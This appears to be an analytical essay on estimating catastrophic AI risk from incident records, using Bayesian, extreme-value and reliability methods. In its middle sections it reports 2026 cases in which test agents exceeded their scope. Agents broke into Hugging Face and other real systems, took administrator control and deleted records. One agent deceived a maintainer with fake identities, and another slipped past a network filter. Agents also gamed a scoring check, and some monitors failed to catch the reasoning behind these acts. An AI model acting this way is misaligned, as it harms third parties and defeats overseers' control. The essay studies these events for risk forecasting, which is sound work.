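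The argument is right about some safety measures. If a developer trains a system to stop making the errors that users notice, but the cause of those errors remains, people will trust the system more and give it more power before that cause produces a serious failure. Other measures don't have this effect. Cappelen and colleagues accept that handles fixed to the cliff could be a great idea, because they make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab if she slips. Similarly, an alarm that stops an AI system in the middle of a forbidden action and sends the record to its developers lets them study the failure without anybody dying. Both kinds of measure would reduce the number of harmful incidents, so a forecaster who sees that number fall needs to know whether the failures have stopped or something is catching them.

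## What the AI incident record shows so far

Recorded AI incidents are increasing. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI did harm or nearly did, lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55 per cent. A separate monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reached 435 incidents a month at the start of 2026 and had recently averaged more than 300, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. That monthly peak exceeds the database's total for all of 2025, so the two must count incidents differently.

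### How the two counts work

Booth (2026), writing in TIME, calls the database a crowd-sourced repository of media reports. Editors number each incident when they add it, which may be long after it happened. Atherton (2026), who writes the database's regular round-ups, counts 148 new entries between May and July 2026 and, in *AI Incident Roundup*, 108 between November 2025 and January 2026. If the numbering is continuous, that leaves 109 for the three months in between, so new entries were flat for half a year and then rose by more than a third. At least part of that rise came from editors working through older news, and the latest entries also include a concentrated batch of reports from Kosovo.

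Totals for past years also change because editors keep adding to them, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). The series covers reported incidents in which AI systems "caused or nearly caused harm" (Our World in Data, 2026), so its totals combine near misses and actual harms.

The OECD's monitor uses software to find AI incidents and hazards in the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into one event, and the monitor then searches these events for AI incidents and hazards. The method was different before November 2024, according to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, so figures from before and after that month cannot safely be compared. The OECD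 paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* compares each theme's share of news coverage rather than totals. The shares show what journalists are writing about, but a theme's share can fall while its incidents increase.

Neither count consists mainly of accidents involving AI systems. Researchers at MIT used a language model to classify every incident in the database. About half of the reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images. The share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose each year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to a system's lack of capability or robustness fell. Much of the rise in incidents therefore reflects people using AI that works, and a learning curve for accidents would have to exclude those cases or count them separately.

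### What a rising count can mean

Like the count of software flaws, neither total has a denominator, because AI use has no unit comparable to airline boardings. A chatbot's one-line answer and an agent's thirty hours of unsupervised work both count as use, but they create very different opportunities for harm.

We can still work out what the totals would mean under different assumptions. Let U be the amount of use, h the number of harmful events per unit of use, and r the share of those events that reach the record. Then

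recorded incidents = U × h × r

The database's total grew by a factor of 1.55 between 2024 and 2025. The table shows what that implies about h.

| Change in use (U) | Change in share recorded (r) | Implied change in harm per unit of use (h) |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Up 55% |
| Up 25% | None | Up 24% |
| Up 25% | Up 25% | Almost none |
| Doubled | None | Down 22% |
| Up 25% | Halved | 2.5 times as high |

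Modest growth in use and in press attention can explain the whole increase without AI becoming any more dangerous to use. But the scenario in the last row is also possible, because journalists may stop reporting each cloned voice or fake video once these are common, and then the record would not show a real decline in safety. The count is consistent with AI becoming safer per use or much less safe, so a forecaster can learn very little from it about the trend in ordinary harm.

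### Ordinary harms and precursors

The total tells a forecaster even less about catastrophe, because every entry counts as one. A better approach is to ask of each event whether it completes part of a path to a catastrophic failure. If it does, it is a precursor. If not, it is an ordinary harm, however serious. An analyst has to write the path down before looking at the events, since almost any event fits some story that a person makes up afterwards. A simple path to losing control of an AI system has four steps:

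1. The system acts outside the limits that people set for it.
2. It gains access to computers or people that it was not supposed to reach.
3. The people responsible fail to notice, or cannot stop it.
4. It gains enough control to do damage on the scale of a society.

A scam with a cloned voice is an ordinary harm. The criminal is in charge throughout, and the harm ends with the victim's loss. A million such scams would do great harm but complete none of the four steps. A fatal crash in a self-driving car is also an ordinary harm by this test, even though it does far more harm than many precursors do.

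Some incidents are doubtful precursors because they belong to another path to catastrophe. In 2022 a fake video circulated of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, surrendering. False orders that soldiers believe could contribute to a much larger war, but few people were likely to act on this one once Zelenskyy had denied it. A lapse at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also doubtful. Its filters against helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on 133 million contractor chats over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nuclear analysts would ask how likely a disaster was while the safeguard was missing. Here that depends on whether any contractor wanted a weapon and could have got real help from the model, so the lapse may have been a precursor with a tiny chance of leading to disaster.

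The incident trackers do not apply this test. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) classifies the year's most alarming AI event as harm to property and organisational assets.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later sent two of its staff and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked alone had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board.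 About 700 of them joined the attack. These agents seem mainly to have been looking for clues about the program that scored the test. OpenAI's version of that program did not make the check they were trying to get around, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its network. They also took administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anyone there knew whose agents were responsible. The company had detected the intrusion through its own monitoring and used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It had to use an openly available model because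 the safeguards on commercial ones could not distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked the work.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the connection open. One model reached a database of several hundred rows of live data. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. The third broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded in its reasoning that the target was real.

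Anthropic reported in a later assessment that the model in the first of these incidents had also deleted records. It disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which the original search had missed. Staff found it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as bad.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to escape containment to take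 these actions.

| | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Anthropic's test runs | AISI's test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 700 agents | 7 runs in four incidents | 19 actions in 10 runs |
| Time to detection | 11 days from reaching the internet to OpenAI's alert; a few days from the break-in for Hugging Face | About three months for the April incident, seven for the January one | At most about three days |
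| Damage | Private code and limited internal data copied, credentials exposed | Credentials and user data taken, records deleted | No real-world harm found |
| Recovery | Both companies rebuilt affected systems, but cannot undo the copying | Two victims were still repairing systems in late July; Anthropic has since notified all of them | AISI stopped the runs within an hour and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind |

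OpenAI's containment took longer than the table suggests. The company began shutdowns on 20 July and by 23 July had reported that every workload using the models was stopped, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family.

The total number of test runs is known, so they give an incident rate, which the public record does not. Anthropic's first search found a break-in in about one run in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in one run in twelve, nearly 2,000 times as often. AISI had given its agents internet access and an especially hard task, and it counted attempts as well as successful break-ins. It found unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, one of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of 44 with the other five models. A forecaster who wants a base rate for misbehaviour by AI agents therefore has several very different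 numbers to choose from, and none of them describes ordinary use, where most safeguards are on.

The Hugging Face attack is a clear precursor. The agents went beyond their task, reached systems they were not supposed to access and gained control of some of them before anyone at OpenAI understood what was happening. They did not reach the fourth step, and people could still turn them off. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Globaia's *Real-world incident record*. She meant a takeover that begins with the AI company itself. Her estimate is a judgement about how many steps were complete, and the remaining ones could be much harder.

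AISI's incident is also a precursor, even though nobody was hurt. An agent deceived real people without being told to, and AISI admits that in several cases its attempts failed only because people were vigilant.

Anthropic's cases are harder to classify because its explanation changed. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had treated the real systems as part of the exercise in their written reasoning. That would make them ordinary accidents caused by a badly connected test. The later assessment found that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards concluding that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran the model from points in the transcript with stronger hints that the internet was real, it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A system that keeps finding reasons to discount the limits on what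 it may do has completed the first step of the path, regardless of who left the connection open.

### Whether the companies learned

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report show that several of the steps needed to learn from a failure had broken down at the company before the attack. An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the July response did not know how significant this was. On 27 June an alert led staff to the same test, and the on-call team advised them that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded a shared software service, staff found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff revoked the agents' access, closed the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day agents had set up a new message board and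 were back on the internet.

The July repair closed the routes but did not remove the agents' reason for using them. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those were probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents had no acceptable way to give up on a task, so many looked for another way to pass.

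Tasks that were or seemed impossible may also have contributed to other incidents. In two of Anthropic's incidents, the model turned to real systems after failing to reach its intended target, and in some AISI runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look unsolvable. AISI does not think this fully explains the behavior, because agents also misbehaved in runs they could have completed properly. But one repair to a shared cause like this can help many systems at once. OpenAI says it is expanding training that rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. Anthropic has added an exercise with no legitimate solution to its pre-release tests, and AISI is adding checks that its tasks are solvable.

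Other evidence suggests that learning is under way. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start its own search two days later, which found failures there too. OpenAI published a detailed account of its mistakes and let outsiders read more than a thousand transcripts. It paused some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the models it planned to release. It now requires monitoring of the models' written reasoning in all tool-using training runs and tests of its more capable models. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to security work, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

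Anthropic's replications are the best evidence on whether fixes carry over from one model to the next. Its researchers rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. That is a large improvement, though the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. At these rates, the newer models would take as many harmful actions as Mythos 5 if they made about 2.7 times as many attempts.

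It is also hard to tell whether a repair caused the improvement. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It suspects that changes in training reduced the problem and has some evidence for this, but a developer that does not know why a failure became rarer cannot be confident that it will stay rare. One of the new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The case of the internal model that stopped its attack is also less encouraging than it first seemed, because the model usually continued the attack when researchers reran it from points in the transcript.

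Detection was weak as well. The first two victims Anthropic contacted had noticed nothing. The office of US Representative Casar wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems "would ever have caught these incidents". Anthropic discovered the January case in August while preparing files for outsiders, which supports the criticism. METR's investigation of OpenAI did not examine the company's planned repairs, so it does not settle whether they work. The investigators also had six days on the premises and relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since asked for much deeper access in such cases, including the ability to rerun the models and interview staff.

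According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Events in September gave this view some support. After a two-week pause in August, OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. On 20 September, the Press Trust of India reported, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. The Associated Press instead linked the September pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

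The September escape came less than four weeks after OpenAI published its plan to prevent another one, but it was a much smaller failure. The reports describe one agent contacting one chatbot, whereas the summer attack involved hundreds of agents. Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI was clearly better at noticing a problem and acting on it than in June, when staff let a suspicious test continue. However, a model it had planned to release still had a version of the fault behind the July attack.

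In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last. The agents in the July attack wrote openly about what they were doing and made little effort to hide from people. A group that covered its tracks might leave no alert to investigate, and a company that had improved everything except detection would then record fewer incidents because it had missed some.

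## What can be inferred from having had no catastrophe

None of the AI incidents on record was a catastrophic failure. ChatGPT reached the public in November 2022, so people have used chatbots on a large scale for about four years without one. Those years are only weak evidence that catastrophe is unlikely, so the estimate of a forecaster who relies on them will mostly reflect what she believed beforehand.

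### Four quiet years

Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is the same number p every year and that the years are independent. The chance of n years without a catastrophe is then (1 − p)^n. A large p makes a quiet record unlikely, so at the usual 95 per cent level we rule out every p that would produce a quiet record less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest p that we can't rule out satisfies

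(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and therefore

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this limit is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For n = 4 the approximation is poor, and the exact limit is 53 per cent a year. If AI had a 53 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, four years without one would still happen one time in twenty.

That figure is an upper limit, not an estimate. The true chance may be far lower, but four years are too few to show it. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent a year would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

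To estimate p, a forecaster needs a prior, a probability distribution representing her beliefs about p before seeing the record. Laplace's rule of succession treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n trials without an event, it puts the chance of an event on the next trial at 1/(n + 2), which is 17 per cent after four years. The Jeffreys prior, which statisticians often use when they have no strong opinion, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1 and gives 0.5/(n + 1), or 10 per cent after four years.

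Both priors imply a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe in the first year, which almost nobody believed in 2022. The last two rows below use more plausible priors.

| Prior | Chance in a year, before any data | Chance in the next year, after four quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 50% | 17% |
| Jeffreys | 50% | 10% |
| As if one catastrophe had occurred in 10 earlier years | 10% | 7% |
| As if one catastrophe had occurred in 100 earlier years | 1% | 0.96% |

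All four forecasters observed the same four years without a catastrophe, but their estimates differ by a factor of 17. The forecaster in the last row has hardly changed their estimate.

### Choosing the unit of exposure

It may be better to count queries than years, since people use AI far more now than they did in 2022. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) mention in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. If the rate had been one billion a day for all four years, the total would be about 1.5 trillion, and 3/n would give an upper limit of about two catastrophes per trillion queries.

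Two in a trillion sounds much safer than 53 per cent a year, but it is the same result. At a billion queries a day, the next year would bring another 365 billion, and the limit for all of them together is again 53 per cent. If past exposure was n units and next year brings m, the limit for next year is

1 − 0.05^(m/n)

so only the ratio of future to past exposure matters. The choice of unit makes a difference when that ratio changes. Suppose that developers released 100 models in the four years and will release 40 in the next one, or that use doubled every year and will double again. (For m future trials, Laplace's rule gives a chance of m/(n + m + 1) that at least one ends in catastrophe.)

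| Unit | Past exposure | Next year's exposure | 95% limit for next year | Laplace's estimate for next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 4 | 1 | 53% | 17% |
| Model release | 100 | 40 | 70% | 28% |
| Use, with the first year's use as 1 | 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 | 16 | 96% | 50% |

If AI use keeps doubling every year, there will be more of it next year than in all earlier years combined, so the whole record amounts to roughly one trial at next year's scale.

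The right unit for counting trials depends on how a catastrophe would come about. If every query carried a small, independent risk, forecasters should count queries. If the danger is that a particular model has hidden aims, a billion harmless answers from that model are not a billion separate trials, and the number of trials is closer to the number of models. If the danger comes mainly from rivalry between companies or governments, years may be a reasonable unit. Nobody knows which of these is right for AI, so anyone who gives a single figure has assumed how the failure would happen, usually without defending that assumption.

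### Use that was not exposure

All of these counts assume that the systems people used could have caused a catastrophe. Lifting 10-kilogram sacks with a rope a thousand times doesn't test whether it can hold 100 kilograms. Similarly, a chatbot that can only write replies in a text window cannot seize control of a computer network, however many people talk to it. Its use counts as exposure to other harms, such as bad medical advice.

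The count of trials should therefore start when systems became able to complete the path to the failure in question. A break-in is one step on the path to losing control of an AI system, and the earliest one that OpenAI or Anthropic has disclosed took place in January 2026. Counting from then gives less than one year of exposure.

| Years that count | 95% limit per year | Laplace | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|
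| 4 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| 2 | 78% | 25% | 17% |
| 1 | 95% | 33% | 25% |
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Even one year may be too many, because nobody has shown that the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have completed the path. If no system so far could have, the correct count is zero years, and the bottom row contains only the priors.

The absence of a catastrophe so far favours neither side, because someone who expects superhuman AI to be lethal and someone who expects it to be safe would both have predicted that the chatbots of 2023 would not destroy a society. Weaker systems can still provide evidence about other questions, such as whether misbehaviour grows with capability and how quickly companies respond to it. A forecaster might also count a year with weak systems as a fraction of a trial, but to choose the fraction she has to know how much less dangerous those systems were than the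 next ones, which is most of what she is trying to estimate.

### Testing for very low failure rates

Aviation engineers faced a similar problem when they put software in charge of aircraft. American guidance from 1988 requires a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", with a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. Koopman (2024), in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, quotes the guidance's definition of such a failure as one that nobody expects during the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. He infers that the number came from the size of a popular fleet and the hours it would fly. Fleets have since grown, and he thinks the number could easily be 10 to 100 times too permissive.

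An acceptable failure rate therefore depends on exposure too. If a company ran a million copies of an AI agent around the clock, one failure per billion hours would mean nearly nine failures a year.

To demonstrate such a rate by testing, engineers need about three times as many failure-free hours as the average time between failures they want to show, the same factor of three as in 3/n. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives this as a rule for certifying software. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours takes 3 billion failure-free hours at 95 per cent confidence, which is about 340,000 years on one machine, and 4.6 billion hours at 99 per cent.

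Butler and Finelli reached much the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

Butler and Finelli then asked whether repairing the software during testing would shorten the wait. Programmers test a program until it fails, fix the fault and test again, and a reliability growth model projects the falling failure rate forwards. This is a learning curve for a single program. In one experiment the chance of failure per input fell quickly, from 98 per cent after the first bug was removed to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. But a system that handles ten inputs a second must fail no more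 than about 3 times in 10^15 inputs to meet the requirement. If the trend continued perfectly, the programmers would reach that rate after removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs in the study, the time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Ladkin and Littlewood treat that paper as one of two standard works on the problem. The other, published by Littlewood and Strigini in 1993, starts from the observer's prior beliefs. Someone who had no strong belief beforehand and has watched a system run for t hours without failure should give it only an even chance of running for another t hours without failure. Laplace's rule gives nearly the same answer. After n trials without a failure, the chance of n more is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), so four years of AI without a catastrophe imply a 56 per cent chance that the next four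 will also pass without one.

Engineers can test some systems to very high standards. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with only one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second, though they add that slow systems usually take longer to test. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, maintains that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels that engineers can justify scientifically "relatively modest". An AI developer could use such testing on a safeguard that has to work only when triggered, such as an emergency shutdown. By Ladkin and Littlewood's rule, 3,000 successful shutdowns in a row would show that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts.

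The developer might then hope to multiply the safeguards' failure rates. If three safeguards each fail once in 1,000 times, independently, all three fail together once in a billion. Butler and Finelli's sharpest warning is about this step. In their example, three teams write separate versions of a program, and the versions vote on each output. Each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about 3 times in 10 billion hours. But suppose the teams made similar mistakes, so two versions actually fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run the system for a hundred years and would have a 92 per cent chance of seeing no joint failure. They would probably conclude that the versions were independent and underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of about 300.

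The teams can easily make similar mistakes. Butler and Finelli recount an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. AI safeguards have already shown the same weakness. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have accepted Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning during its break-in, so the model and its monitor would have failed together.

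Even a very long failure-free record counts as evidence only under strict conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood require that testers detect every failure. Anthropic's record looked cleaner than it was until the company found its January break-in. They also require that future inputs follow exactly the same distribution as past ones. Some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode, and that combination may never have occurred in the operating history. If it occurs occasionally in a new setting, the software will occasionally fail, even though every other input is the same as before. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a jammer.

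### From small failures to the worst one

Testers can't wait for a very rare failure, so they may try to predict it from smaller ones. A city with a hundred years of river records may want a wall that can withstand a flood that comes once in a thousand years. The records may not include such a flood, but the highest levels often follow a regular pattern, which hydrologists extend to estimate larger floods. Extreme value theory is the mathematics of such patterns. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three families of curves, even if the ordinary values are distributed quite differently.

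Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, applied the theory to language models. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison gas will usually refuse again, but over enough attempts it may comply. They define a query's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Researchers can often calculate p without seeing the behaviour, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible output.

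The method has three steps. The researchers convert the p of each test query into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They take the ten highest scores and plot them against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. They then fit a straight line to those ten points and extend it. If the line holds, the elicitation probability Q(n) that one query in n reaches follows

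−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where the fitted line supplies C and k. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which −log Q falls by a third with every tenfold increase in n.

| Number of queries (n) | Chance that the riskiest query succeeds on one attempt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

A developer who tried each of 1,000 queries a few times would almost certainly see no harmful answer. Among 100,000 queries from users, at least one would probably produce a harmful answer if repeated a hundred or so times.

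To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used a test set of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten, a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the researchers' method, which is based on extremes.

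These are good results for a hard problem, but some of the misses must have been very large. If 72 per cent of the forecasts were off by at most one power of ten and the average error across the full set was 1.7 powers of ten, the other 28 per cent were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of more than 3,000. Forecasts of how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions were much closer, but the researchers caution that such answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended settings.

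The largest forecast covered a thousand times as many queries as the test set. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to the billion that users might send in a day would mean covering a million times as many. Jones and colleagues think this requires extrapolating only slightly further along the same line, but they have not checked, because that would take millions to billions of test queries.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes a related forecast. It uses 30 per cent of a set of 7,725 queries to estimate F, the share of queries whose risk is no higher than some threshold, and uses F to forecast the other 70 per cent. The chance that at least one of n future queries exceeds the threshold is 1 − F^n. If none of the sampled queries exceeds it, a plain count gives F = 1 and a forecast of no risk, however many queries follow. A forecaster with zero events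 to count therefore has to fit a curve to forecast any risk above zero.

Both methods assume that test queries and later ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study what happens when the distribution changes, and that attackers adapt and users find new applications as models improve. Their method also extrapolates along a single scale. A query that works once in 60 attempts elicits the same behaviour as one that works once in a million, only more often. Nobody has shown that an AI system's minor misbehaviour and the loss of control over a society lie on one such scale. Even nuclear accidents may not lie on one scale, if the largest radiation releases form a separate group.

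*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models what would happen if there were no shared scale. In the model, a quantity such as a system's computing power or autonomy varies at random. Damage is zero while the quantity stays below a critical threshold. Above it, the system jumps to a different state and the damage can be very large. All the records from below the threshold are therefore zeros, and extreme value theory can't be used to extrapolate from them.

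Perrier also argues that a very large loss is nearly as likely as crossing the threshold, so people could limit the chance of such a loss by limiting the chance of crossing. This holds if damage is unlimited as soon as the system crosses. In his main example, however, the system's new state grows with the square root of its distance past the threshold. If damage is proportional to that state, it starts near zero, and ten times the damage requires going a hundred times as far past the threshold. A system could then cross without causing a disaster, and very large losses could be much rarer than crossings. The model contains no data, and Perrier leaves open what the critical quantity would be in a real AI system. If such a threshold exists, though, we should expect a perfect safety record below it.

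### Whether survivors' records are biased

Some catastrophes would leave nobody to record them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who look at their own past will therefore underestimate how often such events happen.

Their simplest example is a supervolcano. Suppose that the chance P of a huge eruption in a given period is 50 per cent, and that the chance Q of humans surviving it is 10 per cent. Imagine 1,000 planets like ours. On 500 there is no eruption. On the other 500 there is one, and people survive on 50. Of the 550 planets that still have people, only 50 have an eruption in their past, or 9 per cent. The true chance was 50 per cent, which is 5.5 times as high. In general, the factor is

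(1 − P + PQ) / Q

and it grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in historical estimates of events that would certainly kill everyone.

The argument about survivorship bias has been applied mainly to natural hazards, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, whose frequency scientists estimate largely from traces on Earth. Other evidence, such as direct searches for asteroids, can reduce the bias, because an asteroid's orbit is the same whether or not anyone survived the last impact.

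If the argument is right, it undermines the calculation for AI. Anybody alive after four years of chatbots will have seen no extinction, whether the annual risk was 1 per cent or 50, so those years would be no evidence about AI failures that kill everyone.

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues that unobservable histories do not bias risk estimates in the way that survivorship does. An earlier essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, explains a similar objection with an imaginary planet where the sky stays blue only if past catastrophes have not changed it. People who still see a blue sky have, on average, fewer catastrophes in their records than the true rate implies. But once they know their record, the colour of the sky gives them no further information about the risk.

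The equation that Ćirković and colleagues use for a series of disasters supports this objection. Let there be N occasions for a disaster, with a chance r of a disaster on each and a chance β that a disaster is lethal. The probability that people exist and have k disasters in their past is proportional to

r^k × (1 − r)^(N−k) × (1 − β)^k

The last factor does not contain r, so it cancels when a forecaster compares two possible values of r, and she reaches the same estimate as if no disaster could have killed anyone. The bias comes back only if she also divides by the probability that people exist at all, which amounts to treating her own survival as certain from the start.

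The dispute is about whether survival counts as evidence. Suppose a castaway eats the same unknown mushroom every day for a month and stays well. She could never have observed her own death, but it still seems sensible for her to conclude that the mushroom is probably safe. If a thousand castaways on different islands each tried a different mushroom, the survivors' combined record would make unknown mushrooms look safer than they are, but each survivor would still be right to trust her own mushroom more than before.

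Defenders of the anthropic shadow can reply that this gives existence too much weight. One possible justification for the castaway's reasoning is the self-indication assumption, which says that people should treat their own existence as evidence for worlds that contain more observers. *A Pin and a Balloon*, a paper on runaway global warming, argues against the proposal that this assumption exactly offsets the shadow. But the castaway may not need such a general principle, because she knew before her first meal that she might not survive the month. People who wondered in 2022 whether AI would kill them are in the same position, and it seems reasonable for them to count the years since then without a catastrophe as evidence that the risk is lower.

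This dispute matters much less for AI than for asteroids, because the AI record is so short. After four quiet years, the forecaster who began with a 1 per cent annual chance of catastrophe would lower it to 0.96 per cent if survival counts as evidence, and keep it at 1 per cent if it doesn't. For a failure that nearly everyone would survive, the two methods give almost the same answer.

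## How far an incident trend should change the estimate

Four years without a catastrophe barely change the estimate of a forecaster who already thought catastrophic risk was low. A trend in ordinary harms could change it more, because those harms are common enough to count. But it should do so only if she would expect a different trend when catastrophic risk is high than when it is low. Bayes' rule, the theorem on how evidence changes a probability, expresses this condition mathematically.

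### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. It is the only feature of the evidence that should affect the estimate. An observation with a 50 per cent chance if the claim is true and a 60 per cent chance if it is false moves the estimate as far as one with chances of 5 and 6 per cent. If the two chances are equal, the ratio is 1 and the estimate should not change, however vivid the event.

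Consider a forecaster who gives a 10 per cent probability to the claim that catastrophic risk from AI is high. She learns that ordinary harms have fallen. She thinks a fall had a 50 per cent chance of happening if the risk is high and a 60 per cent chance if it is low. Her new odds are

(1/9) × (50/60) = 0.093

which is a probability of 8.5 per cent. The table compares this with two other cases. All the inputs are illustrative, as they are in the later worked examples. The last column assumes that "high" means a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe and "low" means 1 per cent.

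| Evidence | Chance of it if risk is high | Chance of it if risk is low | Likelihood ratio | Probability that risk is high | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 10% | 3.9% |
| Harms fall, and major failures have mostly separate causes | 50% | 60% | 0.83 | 8.5% | 3.5% |
| Harms fall, and major failures share their causes | 20% | 70% | 0.29 | 3.1% | 1.9% |
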